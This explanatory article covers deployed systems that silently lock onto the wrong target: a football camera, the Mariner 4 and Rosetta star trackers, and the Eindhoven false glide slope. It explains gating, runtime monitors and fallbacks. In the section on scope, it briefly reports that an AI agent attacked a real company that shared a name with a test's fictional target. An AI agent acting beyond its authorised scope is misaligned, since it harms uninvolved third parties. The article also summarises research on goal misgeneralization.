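# Deployed autonomous systems that silently locked onto the wrong target

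## How a system comes to follow the wrong thing without showing it

An automated system has a false lock when it has settled on something other than its target and processes new data as if that were the target. The target is whatever the people responsible want the system to act on, such as a ball, a star, a landing path or a patient in need. A harmless example occurred at a football match between Inverness Caledonian Thistle and Ayr United in Inverness, Scotland, on 24 October 2020. Covid rules kept spectators out, and over 1,600 people watched an internet stream from an unmanned camera. Pixellot supplied the camera, with software meant to keep it on the light-coloured ball. The sun was out, and the camera repeatedly swung away from play to follow a bald linesman's head. According to the Inverness Courier's *Inverness Caley Thistle fans puzzled after unmanned camera followed linesman's head*,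 viewers missed the build-up to Ayr's goal, and the commentator explained the problem and apologised. The date comes from a viewer's post about that apology, which PetaPixel's *AI Tracking Camera Mistakes Referee’s Bald Head for a Soccer Ball* (2020) reproduced.

How much of the match viewers missed is less certain. STV News' *Camera confuses linesman’s bald head for ball during match* (2020) reports that the camera tracked the head "intermittently". The league's spokesperson described "a few brief instances", while one angry supporter claimed to have seen the ball for only half the match. Nobody seems to have timed it, and both the league and the supporter had reasons to skew the figure, so "intermittently" is probably the fairest description.

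*DeepBall* (2019), a paper on detecting footballs in video, had already listed players' heads among the things that can look like the ball. Better detectors have not removed the problem. Tshiani (2026), in *A Computer Vision Framework for Multi-Class Detection and Tracking*, trained a detector on match footage and still found false positives from boots and bald heads. About nine in ten of its ball detections were correct, but it found only about half of the 45 balls in the test images. Software that relies on such detections to follow the ball will often have no ball to follow and will occasionally follow a head instead.

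Pixellot acknowledged the problem with the linesman and promised an improvement for the next game, but did not say how the camera chose what to follow. Even so, a textbook tracker is enough to reproduce the error.

### The tracking loop

A tracker keeps an estimate of where its target is and revises it many times a second, as a detector supplies new candidate positions. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the equations for each step. The tracker first predicts the target's new position by moving the old estimate forward according to a model of how the target moves, and widens its uncertainty because the model is imperfect. It then applies a gate, which discards every candidate too far from the prediction to be plausible, and picks the nearest of those that remain. Deciding which new measurement belongs to the object already being followed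 is called data association. Finally, the tracker updates its estimate by shifting it towards the chosen candidate, and narrows its uncertainty. The tracker has a lock once it has settled on one candidate and interprets new data on the basis of that choice.

"Near" here takes uncertainty into account. In one dimension the squared distance is

d² = (z − ẑ)² / S

where z is the measured position, ẑ the predicted position, and S the variance that the tracker expects in the difference between them. S adds the uncertainty of the prediction to the noise of the detector, so d counts standard deviations. (With more dimensions S becomes a matrix, and the quantity is the squared Mahalanobis distance.) If the model is right, d² for the true target follows a known distribution, the chi-square, and designers set the gate from it. A gate of 9 in one dimension means three standard deviations, which lets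 the true target in about 99.7 percent of the time.

Suppose the tracker predicts that the ball will be 10.0 m along the touchline, with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, so S is 0.25. A player has just struck the ball in a way the motion model did not account for, so the ball is actually at 11.6 m. A linesman's head is at 10.4 m.

| Frame | Predicted position | Candidate | Measured position | d² | Within the gate of 9? |
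|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 m | Ball | 11.6 m | 1.6² / 0.25 = 10.24 | No |
| 1 | 10.0 m | Head | 10.4 m | 0.4² / 0.25 = 0.64 | Yes |
| 2 | 10.3 m | Ball | 13.0 m | 2.7² / 0.25 = 29.16 | No |
| 2 | 10.3 m | Head | 10.5 m | 0.2² / 0.25 = 0.16 | Yes |

The tracker rejects the ball and follows the head. A wider gate would not have prevented this error. A gate of 16 would admit both candidates, but the tracker would still choose the head because it is closer to the predicted position.

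The update then moves the estimate toward the head and reduces the tracker's calculated uncertainty. Suppose S is the sum of 0.16 from the prediction and 0.09 from the detector. The tracker moves its estimate by 0.16 / 0.25 = 0.64 of the error, from 10.0 m to about 10.3 m, and the variance of the estimate falls to (1 − 0.64) × 0.16, or about 0.058. The standard deviation therefore drops from 0.4 m to 0.24 m. The variance calculation does not use the measured position z, so the uncertainty falls by the same amount whether the measurement came from the ball or the head.

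By the second frame, assuming the uncertainty has grown back to 0.5 m, the head fits the prediction better than before and the tracker no longer considers the ball. A linesman jogging in a straight line is easier to predict than a football. The tracker can return to the ball only if the ball passes close to the head, or if the detector loses the head and the tracker has to search again. Something similar may explain why the Inverness camera strayed from the ball and returned to it.

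### Small errors around the wrong object

The only error the tracker can compute is the gap between its prediction and the candidate it chose. After it switches from the ball to the head, its predictions come from following the head, so a small gap means it is predicting the head well. Viewers care about the gap between the estimate and the ball, which the tracker can't compute without the ball's true position.

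Engineers have a standard test for each gap. *5G ISAC-Based UAV Detection and 3-D Tracking Using Uplink Sounding Reference Signals* (2026), a simulation study of following drones with mobile-network signals, reports both. The normalized innovation squared, which is d² in several dimensions, needs no ground truth. The normalized estimation error squared does, because it compares the estimate with the true state. The simulated filter scored below the expected value on the first test and above it on the second, so it looked cautious on the internal test but was in fact overconfident. The cause was a two-dimensional model of a three-dimensional problem, not a swapped object, but the result shows that a tracker can pass the internal test while failing the test against the true state.

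The error is small partly because the tracker chooses which measurement to use. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (Or, 2025) calculates this effect for a two-dimensional tracker whose model is perfectly correct. Without selection, d² should average 2. A gate that admits 95 percent of true measurements lowers the average to 1.69 because it discards the large errors. If the tracker always takes the nearest candidate inside the gate, the average is 0.91 with two candidates and 0.19 with ten. These figures do not carry over to Inverness, because the paper assumes that all the candidates scatter around the prediction in the same way, and a linesman's head does not. The direction of the effect does carry over, so the chosen error tends to be smaller when more candidates crowd around a prediction, which is also when a swap is most likely.

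Many trackers score a candidate on its appearance as well as its position, and use the score as a measure of confidence. Monroy Muñoz, Verma and Timans (2026) point out in *Detecting Object Tracking Failure via Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that such scores "can remain deceptively high" after a tracker has drifted. In one of their examples, a tracker lost the sheep it was following in a video, but its peak similarity score stayed high, and a failure detector using that score never raised an alert. The same detector clearly caught the failure when it compared the tracker's box with one drawn by a human annotator.

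Two other internal signals, which compare the present score with its own recent past, did better on the sheep. They registered several dips that eventually added up to real evidence of failure. A swap can therefore leave a trace inside the tracker, but the trace fades. Monroy Muñoz and colleagues note that internal signals cannot distinguish following the right object well from following another object well. A recovery in the score may only mean that the tracker has a good lock on the new object.

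### Lookalikes, proxies and things out of scope

The camera was meant to follow the ball but instead followed a lookalike object, the linesman's head, which produced similar readings. The ball and the head do differ, so a sharper image or a second viewpoint can usually tell them apart.

Other systems go wrong even though they measure correctly. Often a system cannot measure what its owners want, so it pursues a proxy, a quantity that usually changes with it. A hallway thermostat, for example, uses the hall's temperature as a proxy for the warmth of the whole house. This works quite well until somebody leaves the front door open. Then the heating keeps running to bring the hall up to 20 degrees, and the bedrooms become stifling. Since the hall reading is already correct, it would help to measure the temperature in the bedrooms, but not to install a more accurate thermometer in the hall.

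A system can also correctly identify something it has no right to act on. Its scope is the set of things it has authority to act on. Scope matters most for AI agents, which are language models that use tools such as a command line or a browser to carry out tasks over many steps. In 2026, one agent attacked a real company that, according to Fortune (2026), shared a name with the fictional target of a test. A system cannot determine its scope from sensor readings. Scope depends on a contract, an access list or somebody's intention, and the system has that information only if someone has supplied it.

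Following the wrong target is different from having the right target and failing to reach it. A camera with a slow motor may lose the ball on every long pass, but it can measure the gap between where it points and where it should point, and a faster motor fixes the problem. The Inverness camera was following the linesman's head, so a faster motor would only have kept the head closer to the centre of the picture.

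Goal misgeneralization is the machine learning term for a trained system competently pursuing the wrong goal. Experimental work on it goes back to *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which studied agents that learn from rewards. In a setting unlike its training, such an agent may still avoid obstacles skilfully but navigate to the wrong place. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes this from capability misgeneralization, where the agent becomes incompetent, and points out that a better planner can make a wrong goal more harmful. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained over a hundred agents to reach coloured shapes in mazes and then gave them pairs of objects to choose between. A simple ranking of the objects predicted about 90 percent of the preferences held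 back for testing, and preferences from a first stage of training persisted through a second stage with a different goal.

### Monitors, uncertainty signals and handoffs

The usual defences against a false lock are a runtime monitor, an uncertainty signal and a human handoff. All three depend on information that does not come from the lock.

A runtime monitor is a separate check that watches a system while it operates and can warn, block or stop it. It often works with a fallback, a restricted and safer behaviour that the system switches to when a check fails. For a football camera, a fixed wide shot of the pitch would be enough. The monitor also needs something to compare the system's output with, and in a football match the players are a good candidate. Tshiani's detector missed about half the balls but found 98 percent of the players, and players gather where the ball is. Even a fairly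 crude check ought to flag a supposed ball that moves up and down outside the touchline while play goes on elsewhere.

Extra sensors are the classic source of such comparisons, and Gammelli and colleagues list consistency checks among the reasons to install them. They also warn that sensors can share errors through common timing, mounting or processing. Under the formula for combining independent readings, two readings with a standard deviation of 0.5 m each give an estimate with a standard deviation of 0.35 m. The formula gives the same result if both readings come from the same sunlit head, so the second sensor makes a false lock look more precise.

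Good statistics cannot make up for a dependent signal either. The failure detector that Monroy Muñoz and colleagues built keeps a running score, which starts at 1 and is multiplied in every frame by 1 + λ(ε − M), where M measures tracking quality between 0 and 1, ε is the lowest acceptable quality, and λ sets how strongly each frame counts. The score rises when quality falls below ε, and the alarm goes off when it reaches 10. The probability of a false alarm is at most one in ten, however long the video is. The method kept to this limit in tests that used human-drawn boxes for M. On one collection of slow-moving videos, it took between 102 and 178 frames on average to detect a failure, or roughly three and a half to six seconds. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, and a deployed camera has no human-drawn boxes. If M measures how well the tracker follows whatever it is following, a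 steady lock on a head counts as good tracking.

In *When Trackers Fail*, Bundele, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that has its own reference for the target. They started with SAM3, a model that outlines a chosen object and follows it through a video, and added a second model that compares the current track with the earliest images of the target, from before the tracker could go wrong. If the second model judges that the tracker has the wrong object, a third model proposes a correction. On 160 difficult videos the system made 88 corrections, of which 67 improved the tracking, 19 made it worse and 2 made no difference. In 17 cases SAM3 had been right and the correction all but destroyed a good track, so a monitor that can intervene can also cause the kind of error it is meant to prevent. The second model caught 60 percent of the failures that the researchers could score, and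 about 77 percent of its alarms were right.

The design can also miss silent errors because, to save time and avoid needless corrections, it skips the check whenever SAM3's confidence is above a threshold. The full system takes 72 seconds per video, compared with 12 for SAM3 alone. But a tracker that has settled on the wrong object is likely to be confident, and the system then does not compare that object with the early images. Instability in SAM3's confidence did prompt more of the useful corrections than any other trigger, which agrees with what the sheep video suggested about swaps leaving traces when they happen.

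An uncertainty signal is any output that shows how likely a system is to be wrong. The 0.24 m in the worked example is misleading because it measures uncertainty about the followed object's position, on the assumption that the object is the ball. To help against a false lock, the signal has to include the possibility that the system is following the wrong object. Some trackers manage this by keeping several possible associations and using later data to choose between them. Gammelli and colleagues describe a version for robots that build maps as they move, in which many hypotheses run in parallel, each with its own associations, and those that explain later measurements badly are dropped. This is more robust but takes more computing. It also works only if the right candidate passes the gate, and the ball in the example, at 10.24 against a limit of 9, would not have. Even a well-calibrated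 signal is useful only if a rule or a person acts when it rises.

In a human handoff, the system passes a decision or control to a person. That person needs a view of the situation that doesn't depend on what the system reports, enough time to use it, and a way to take over. The first condition was met in Inverness, where the commentator knew what the camera was doing wrong and viewers could see a head where the ball should have been. But the camera had no operator to take control, and it gave no warning, which made the error silent. So the commentator apologised, supporters complained on Facebook at full time, and the repair had to wait for the next match.

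## Spacecraft star trackers that took dust for stars: Mariner 4 and Rosetta

Spacecraft, unlike the Inverness camera, have operators, but the operators work through a radio link that fails if the craft turns its antenna away from Earth. A craft usually holds its orientation using a star tracker, an optical sensor that finds a star and measures how far it is from the centre of view. NASA's *Spacecraft Star Trackers* (1970), a guide for designers, describes two outputs. The presence signal gives the brightness of the object in view, and the error signal gives its distance off centre. The control system turns the craft or the tracker to reduce the error signal to zero.

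NASA launched Mariner 4 towards Mars on 28 November 1964. Sun sensors kept its solar panels facing the Sun, which left the craft free to roll about the line to the Sun. It set its roll angle by tracking the bright star Canopus. For a craft travelling between the planets, Canopus is always nearly at right angles to the Sun, so it is fairly easy to keep sunlight out of the tracker. The main antenna had a narrow beam and was fixed to the body, so if the tracker locked onto the wrong star, the craft could hold steady with its antenna pointing away from Earth. An engine burn that relied on that orientation would push the craft in the wrong direction.

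### Mariner 4's search for Canopus

To find Canopus, Mariner 4 rolled slowly until something within set brightness limits entered the tracker's view, then stopped rolling and locked onto it. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission, did not expect this to work the first time. According to JPL's *Mariner Mars 1964 Project Report* (1967), the engineers planned to let the craft settle on whatever it found, identify the object, and order a new search if necessary. The craft settled on five wrong targets in little more than a day.

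| Time (GMT) | What the tracker locked on to | Angle around the Sun line, measured from Canopus |
|---|---|---|
| 29 November, 07:07 | Earthlight reflected in the optics | about 129° |
| Later that morning, time unknown | Alderamin | 171° |
| 29 November, 13:26 | Regulus | 278° |
| 30 November, 09:20 | Naos | 338° |
| 30 November, 10:46 | Gamma Velorum | 343° |
| 30 November, 10:59 | Canopus | 0° |

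The Earthlight was bright enough to end the search but gave no usable direction. The gas jets fired at random in response to noise, and the craft drifted about 42 degrees until it picked up Alderamin, a star one-twentieth as bright as Canopus. It later lost Alderamin because the signal fell below the lower brightness limit. It then locked onto Regulus, which registered at about a quarter of the brightness expected of Canopus, and stayed on it until the next day.

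Brightness alone was a poor way to identify a star, so the engineers used the order in which stars passed through the tracker's view. They had computed what the tracker should register at each angle of a full roll, and during the flight they began laying that prediction, on a transparent sheet, over the live trace from a chart recorder. At first they mistook light from Earth for the star Markab, but they began to doubt this when the next stretch of roll did not match a search starting from Markab. The stretch after Regulus matched the prediction almost exactly, and from there they could step the craft to Canopus with two more commands. A separate sensor, placed to detect Earth when the tracker was on Canopus, gave them further confidence.

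### A check that threw out the right star

On 2 December the brightness reading jumped from 100 to 130 percent of the expected value, then fell to 50 percent within 12.6 seconds. The error signal changed faster than the craft could have rolled. Mariner 4 started a new search and recovered Canopus almost at once. JPL's *Mariner IV Plasma Experiment Failed*, a press release from 7 December, reports that the craft rolled 342 degrees in 44 minutes that day and stopped at Gamma Velorum. This left it about 17 degrees short of the star it had started from.

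The engineers concluded that sunlit specks of dust were drifting past the sensor. They estimated that each flash lasted less than half a second, too short for the craft to turn and follow the speck. The tracker had an upper brightness limit to stop it from settling on anything too bright to be Canopus, but the limit stayed in force after the tracker had found Canopus. When a flash exceeded the limit, the logic treated the correct lock as a false one and began a search, which turned the craft away from Canopus. The tracker had nevertheless accepted Regulus, Naos and Gamma Velorum, whose brightness fell within the same limits.

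After several more brief losses of lock, the controllers locked the craft back onto Canopus on 17 December and disabled the brightness limits. They saw about 40 more roll disturbances during the mission, but the craft never lost Canopus again. During one disturbance, in June 1965, the tracker registered 25 times the brightness of Canopus.

The command also had a drawback, because the brightness logic controlled the automatic search and the gyroscopes, which measure rotation. With the limits off, a craft that lost Canopus for some other reason could not search for it again until it received a command from Earth. It could also, in principle, follow a bright speck that moved slowly enough. JPL put the chance of a disturbance that would knock the craft well away from the Sun at between one in ten thousand and one in a million, and accepted that risk. Leaving the limits on looked much worse. The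 engineers estimated that if the limits stayed on and the command link failed, the main antenna would be usable for less than a tenth of the cruise, and the craft would have less than a one in ten chance of being on Canopus when it reached Mars.

For later missions, they recommended enforcing the upper brightness limit only during the search. Earth was the only object brighter than Canopus to enter the tracker's field, and it did so at the very beginning, so the limit served no useful purpose once the tracker had locked onto the star.

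The evidence for dust is good but circumstantial. Tests on a duplicate spacecraft made an electrical fault unlikely, and the sensor could reportedly detect a speck 0.13 mm across from 760 metres away. Strong disturbances coincided with two of the four occasions when something shook the craft, so the dust probably came off Mariner 4 itself. It is less clear what loosened the dust during the quiet months. JPL favoured tiny meteoroids, but the craft's dust detector never registered a hit at the same time as a disturbance.

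### Rosetta among the false stars

Rosetta, a European Space Agency (ESA) probe, reached comet 67P/Churyumov–Gerasimenko in August 2014. Its star trackers automatically recognised patterns of stars, much as JPL's engineers had done with their transparent sheet. Patterns are harder to mistake than single stars, but only if most of the points in view are stars. The comet threw off more and more dust as it approached the Sun.

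On 14 February 2015 Rosetta passed 6 km above the comet's surface. COBS's *CometWatch*, which reproduces ESA's account, reports that the star tracker began losing stars two hours before closest approach and sometimes locked on to false ones. Rosetta switched to its backup tracker, which then had trouble too. Sylvain Lodiot, the operations manager, said that the spacecraft had escaped an automatic shutdown "with a lot of luck".

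The next close flyby, on 28 March, took Rosetta to about 14 km from the surface. *Rosetta mission status* (Martin, Taylor and colleagues, 2015) reports that tracking trouble started 50 km from the comet, despite measures taken after February. Rosetta lost tracking completely at 23 km and regained it at 75 km, around 24 hours later. According to ESA slides, stars made up only a few percent of the objects in the tracker's image.

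The news agency AFP (2015) blamed the antenna's drift on debris that the trackers had mistaken for stars, but the mission team's report, published by ESA, gives a slightly different mechanism. While the trackers were out of action, Rosetta estimated its orientation by adding up the rotation that its gyroscopes measured, so small measurement errors accumulated. *Rosetta Navigation during the End of Mission Phase* (Muñoz, Companys and colleagues, 2017) gives the antenna's half beam width as about 0.5 degrees, so an average error of 0.02 degrees an hour would take Earth to the edge of the beam in about a day. Ground stations recorded a significant drop in the signal. The antenna therefore drifted because Rosetta had no usable stars, a condition that the system could detect.

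After the trackers recovered, Rosetta automatically corrected its antenna and the signal returned to full strength, but the trackers were still taking dust for stars. An on-board runtime monitor compared their measurements with the gyroscopes' measurements. If a tracker matched a handful of dust grains to a known pattern and reported an orientation two degrees from the last one, the monitor could detect the error because the gyroscopes would not have measured a two-degree turn. Martin and colleagues say that locks on dust triggered this check twice. The craft changed its configuration after the first alarm and went into safe mode after the second, on the Sunday afternoon.

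### How the errors came to light

The gyroscopes were a useful check because they do not depend on light. Rosetta's second star tracker could not serve as one because it looked into the same dust and behaved like the first. Unlike star trackers, gyroscopes are reliable over minutes but drift over a day, so they could expose a sudden false lock but could not replace the star trackers for the whole flyby. The fading radio signal also gave people on Earth an indication of where the craft was pointing that did not depend on either sensor.

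Safe mode is a fallback that a spacecraft enters when certain measurements leave their normal range. Rosetta switched off its science instruments and prioritized its safety. The disagreement between the two sensors was enough to trigger safe mode, so the software did not have to identify dust as the problem or determine which sensor was wrong.

Mariner 4 lost Canopus on 4 December 1964, about 50 seconds into the sequence for a course correction. Its controllers did not yet have the dust theory, but they could see that there was too little time to find the star again before the first programmed turn, so they cancelled the sequence. The correction succeeded the next day. It moved the craft from a path that would have missed Mars by some 243,000 km, on the wrong side, to one that passed within about 10,000 km.

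The controllers also had time to wait because Mariner 4 transmitted through a second antenna with a much broader beam until March 1965, so a wrong star did little immediate harm. After the loss of lock on 7 December, they left the craft on Gamma Velorum while they worked out a plan. If they had needed the narrow beam from the start, every false lock would have cut off the telemetry they were using to diagnose it.

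### What safe mode cost

Rosetta's team restored the craft to normal status by the Monday, but the safe mode had sent it on an escape path to about 400 km from the comet. It returned to 140 km on 8 April. The team then ruled out close flybys for the time being and planned new trajectories starting at around 100 km. They also stopped trying to predict safe paths far ahead. Muñoz and colleagues describe how, at each planning cycle, the team used the background light and the number of false stars in the trackers to judge how much dust the craft could tolerate, and moved it further out when performance came close to the limit.

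Rosetta's images lost considerable detail at greater distances. In a picture taken 7 km from the comet's centre in May 2016, each pixel covered 0.13 metres (ESA, 2016). From 100 km, each pixel from the same camera would cover about 1.8 metres. Some measurements may have been possible only at the shorter distance, since Rosetta's gas instrument detected krypton and xenon only during the low orbits of May 2016.

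Those orbits also exposed a weakness in safe mode, which needed the star trackers to keep Rosetta's antenna pointed at Earth. Safe mode had protected the spacecraft in 2015 partly because the trackers started working again. In 2016 the team stepped down gradually from 10 km to 7 km and saw no significant tracker problems until 28 May, when the trackers lost the stars and could not find them again. Rosetta went into safe mode, but without an absolute measurement of its orientation, its antenna drifted off Earth, and the ground received no signal for about 24 hours. The controllers sent commands without knowing whether they would arrive, and recovered the spacecraft just in time to prepare its next manoeuvre.

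ESA planned to take the star trackers out of the control loop for the final descent to the comet in September 2016, according to AFP's *Europe's comet orbiter back* (2016). As with JPL's decision in 1964 to disable the brightness limits, the engineers judged that an unreliable safeguard or sensor was more dangerous than none. Flying without star trackers suits a short descent better than a long cruise, because gyroscope errors have less time to build up.

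The longer-term remedy is a tracker that ignores dust better. In its 1970 guide, NASA suggested accepting only signals that persist or repeat as a steady star's would, and rejecting sources that move relative to the background stars. According to *Near-Comet Spacecraft Operations* (2022), next-generation trackers are expected to solve Rosetta's problem with better algorithms for rejecting transient objects.

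## An airliner autopilot that captured a false landing path: Eindhoven, 2013

On 31 May 2013, the autopilot of a Ryanair Boeing 737 captured a false landing path near Eindhoven, in the Netherlands. The nose rose sharply, and within seconds the aircraft was close to a stall about 1,000 feet above the ground. The false signals that can mislead an airliner's autopilot are always in the same place, and pilots had known about them for years. But according to the Dutch Safety Board's *Dangerous autopilot response due to false glide slope*, people in aviation mistakenly believed that a false landing path would still lead an aircraft to the runway, only more steeply.

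### One true path and its copies

The instrument landing system (ILS) guides aircraft to a runway by radio, which matters most when cloud hides the ground. One set of antennas, the localizer, gives left and right guidance. A second set, beside the touchdown zone, defines the glide slope, a descent path that usually meets the runway at 3 degrees. This second set radiates two signals, an upper one carrying a 90 Hz tone and a lower one carrying a 150 Hz tone (*Factor of Interest*, AeroSafety World, 2014). A receiver in the aircraft compares the tones. If the 150 Hz tone is stronger, the aircraft is too low and the guidance is "fly up". If the 90 Hz tone is stronger, the guidance is "fly down". When the tones are equally strong, the aircraft is on the path.

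The copies arise because the system uses the ground as a mirror. In the simplest of the common designs, the null-reference type, one antenna stands twice as high as the other on the same mast. Waves from each reach the aircraft both directly and by reflection, and they reinforce each other at some angles and cancel at others. The lower antenna supplies a carrier wave with equal amounts of both tones, and the upper one supplies the difference between the tones. Over flat ground and at small angles, the guidance is proportional to

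g = cos(30θ)

where θ is the aircraft's angle above the ground in degrees, as seen from the antenna, and a positive g means "fly up".

| Angle θ | g | Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 2° | 0.5 | Fly up |
| 3° | 0 | On the path |
| 4° | −0.5 | Fly down |
| 8° | −0.5 | Fly down |
| 9° | 0 | On a false path |
| 10° | 0.5 | Fly up |

Around 6 degrees the signals from both antennas cancel, so the receiver may have no reliable signal. Elsewhere between 3 and 9 degrees, an aircraft gets the correct instruction to descend, as Claims Journal (2014) reported from the Board's findings. Above 9 degrees the guidance reverses, so an aircraft at 10 degrees, which is far too high, receives the same signal as one at 2 degrees.

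The reversal also makes the 9-degree path impossible to hold, because an aircraft that drifts above it gets a "fly up" signal that takes it further away. Near 3 degrees, the same drift produces a "fly down" signal that brings the aircraft back.

Measurements of real antennas agree with this. Schuurman (2016), one of the Board's investigators, describes the work in *A global safety deficiency*. The Board measured the M-array type in test flights, and the US Federal Aviation Administration measured the null-reference and sideband-reference types. The guidance always reversed at 9 degrees and sometimes at about 6. The Board left out two rarer types, so this finding does not cover every runway. Routine inspection flights had never revealed the reversal because international rules do not require checking the signal above 5.25 degrees.

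### The approach

The 737 was arriving from Palma de Mallorca with 124 passengers. The cloud base was 300 feet, so the pilots could not expect to see the runway until very late. *B738, vicinity Eindhoven Netherlands, 2013*, a detailed summary of the Board's report, explains why the aircraft was too high. To shorten the route, the controller gave headings that should have lined the aircraft up with the runway 6 nautical miles out, at 2,000 feet. But the controller had no information about the wind at that height, and a 30-knot wind was pushing the aircraft towards the airport. The aircraft lined up only about 4 miles out, well above the glide slope.

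From there it descended roughly parallel to the correct path and 1,000 feet above it. On such a course, the aircraft's angle above the horizon, measured from the antenna, steadily increases. The angle is about 5 degrees at 4 miles away and nearly 8 degrees at 2 miles. The 737 was therefore approaching the 9-degree path from below even as it descended.

At around 1,300 feet the captain told the first officer that a landing was very unlikely and that they should prepare to go around, which means abandoning the approach and climbing away to try again. Ryanair's rules required a go-around if the approach was not stable by 1,000 feet. Meanwhile, the crew left the autopilot on, in the mode that captures a glide slope.

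The autopilot captured the false glide slope at 1,060 feet, 0.85 miles from the start of the runway. The nose rose from 0.5 degrees at about 3 degrees a second, and the autothrottle raised the engines' fan speed from 30 to 90 percent to hold 135 knots. The captain said it was probably a false glide slope and called for a go-around, but the autopilot stayed engaged. Two seconds later, with the nose at 24 degrees, the stick shaker went off. This device rattles the control column when the wing is close to stalling, or losing lift because it meets the air at too steep an angle.

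The first officer pressed the go-around button at almost the same moment, and the autopilot disconnected. The nose rose to 26.5 degrees before the crew began to push it down, although AeroSafety World gives the maximum as 24.5 degrees. The speed fell to 97.5 knots at 1,267 feet. The stick shaker stopped for a second and started again, and the captain helped the first officer push the nose lower. Three seconds later the stick shaker stopped, with the speed at 103 knots and rising. The crew climbed to 2,000 feet and landed normally on the second attempt.

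### What the cockpit displayed

For most of the approach, the glide slope pointer correctly sat at the "fly down" end of its scale. At about 1.5 miles it moved all the way to "fly up", the same reading it would give in an aircraft well below the real path. According to AeroSafety World, no instrument of the time warned pilots that the signal had reversed.

The autopilot steered by the aircraft's deviation from the beam, which passes through zero at 9 degrees as well as at 3. *Incident to the AIRBUS* (2021), a report on a later case by the BEA, France's air accident investigator, describes the capture logic for an Airbus. Once the crew arms approach mode, the autopilot captures the glide slope when the deviation falls below two dots on the pilots' display, without comparing the signal with the aircraft's altitude or distance. The 737 evidently had no effective check of this kind either.

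The football camera's calculated error probably stayed small while it followed the linesman's head. At Eindhoven the deviation grew after the capture, but the autopilot had no rule for treating a large deviation as evidence of a wrong path. It raised the nose, as it would have if the aircraft had been below the real glide slope. That increased the deviation, so the autopilot commanded more climb.

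Pilots can also misread the display. In March 2012, an Air France Airbus A340 was approaching Paris before dawn, far above the glide slope. Its tired crew saw the pointer move as if they were closing on the 3-degree path from above, but according to the BEA's *Approach above glide path, interception of ILS sidelobe signal* (2013), they were closing on a false path of about 10 degrees from below. The autopilot raised the nose from 1 to 26 degrees in 12 seconds. The crew disconnected it, then switched it back on for the go-around, not noticing that it was still in glide slope mode. The aircraft began to descend, and the captain took eight seconds to recognise the problem and switch the autopilot off again.

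The stick shaker was a useful backstop at Eindhoven because it responds to the wing's angle to the airflow, which a reversed radio signal cannot falsify. But it detects an approaching stall rather than its cause, and it could not go off until the false lock had used up most of the safety margin. The captain had suspected the real cause two seconds before it went off. A false lock can also push the nose down, and Airbus describes an event in which this kind of capture produced an excessive pitch-down order. A stall warning would be of little use in that case because a diving aircraft gains speed.

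### Altitude against distance

A simple calculation exposes the false path before the autopilot captures it. A nautical mile is 6,076 feet, so an aircraft d miles from the antenna on a path of angle θ should be at a height of

h = 6,076 × d × tan θ

A 3-degree path descends 318 feet per mile, and a 9-degree path descends 962 feet per mile. The Board recommended that pilots work out the correct height in their heads by multiplying the distance to the runway by three, which gives the height in hundreds of feet.

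| Distance | 3-degree path | Pilots' rule | 9-degree path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 miles | 1,270 ft | 1,200 ft | 3,850 ft |
| 2 miles | 640 ft | 600 ft | 1,920 ft |
| 1 mile | 320 ft | 300 ft | 960 ft |

At the moment of capture the rule gives 0.85 × 3, or about 255 feet. The 737 was at 1,060 feet, four times as high. (The antenna usually stands about 1,000 feet beyond the start of the runway. Measured from there, the aircraft's angle was just under 10 degrees, close to the false path.)

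The check would have shown a large error about 75 seconds before capture, assuming a speed of 150 knots. When the aircraft lined up 4 miles out, the rule gave a height of 1,200 feet, and the aircraft was roughly 1,000 feet higher. The altimeter and the distance reading do not depend on the glide slope signal, so they can reveal an error in it, much as Rosetta's gyroscopes could for its star trackers.

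The crew already knew they were high, as did the crews in the similar cases the Board found. They misjudged where they would meet the correct path and delayed the decision to go around. A calculated height helps with the misjudgment. Addressing the delay requires a limit at which the crew must give up the approach, and someone must disconnect the autopilot when they do. The Board thought the crew's confidence in very reliable automation had probably contributed to the delay. This is plausible but hard to test, because the cockpit voice recording no longer existed.

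### Twenty-three similar reports

Schuurman found four similar events in European databases from 2011 to 2013, and 19 more in a US database of voluntary reports. They involved several types of aircraft. In one event, a KLM Cityhopper Embraer 190 captured the 9-degree path near Amsterdam in February 2011, at 2,100 feet and 1.8 miles from the runway (Aviation Safety Network, 2020). The nose rose suddenly and the stall warning went off, as happened at Eindhoven two years later. Voluntary reports are not a reliable measure of how often such events happen, but these were enough to show that Eindhoven was not an isolated case.

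Nobody had connected these events, because the databases listed most of them as human error or faulty ground equipment and did not separate aircraft above the glide slope from aircraft below it. Airlines and regulators looked for risks by counting reports, and the handful they had was too few to show a trend. The simulators available for training did not reproduce the pitch-up, so they could not help either.

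The Eindhoven incident was also nearly overlooked. Neither the crew nor air traffic control reported it correctly, and Ryanair at first rated it as minor. The airline recognised its importance four days later, during a routine review of flight data. By then, newer recordings had overwritten the data on the voice recorder and the main flight data recorder, so investigators had to rely on a second set of flight data that Ryanair had kept.

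### Changes since 2013

The Dutch Safety Board issued an international safety alert in November 2013 and published its final reports in June 2014. It asked regulators to revise their guidance and training, and Ryanair to improve its incident reporting. It also asked the Dutch defence minister to make military controllers take account of winds at altitude. In Australia, where M-array antennas are common, Airservices Australia passed the alert on to pilots in *Potential safety issue when above normal glidepath on ILS approaches* (2014).

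The simplest remedy is to approach the glide slope from below, because the aircraft then reaches the 3-degree path first. The Dutch air force required this whenever its controllers direct an aircraft to an ILS approach. Ryanair restricted how close to the runway its pilots may join the glide slope from above, and planned to install a display of the aircraft's vertical path. Boeing said it would add a warning to the 737 training manual and change the flight control computer to limit the climb rate in glide slope mode.

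France's BEA had asked European regulators to ensure that autopilots do not capture false paths, or at least that they alert the crew, and separately to prevent extreme pitch angles. Airbus developed a protection that addresses the pitch angle by keeping the aircraft level, instead of climbing, when the autopilot captures a false glide slope. The autopilot can still capture the wrong path, but doing so is much less dangerous. The protection is standard on the A350, A380 and A320neo, and Airbus planned to extend it to the older A320 family from 2023.

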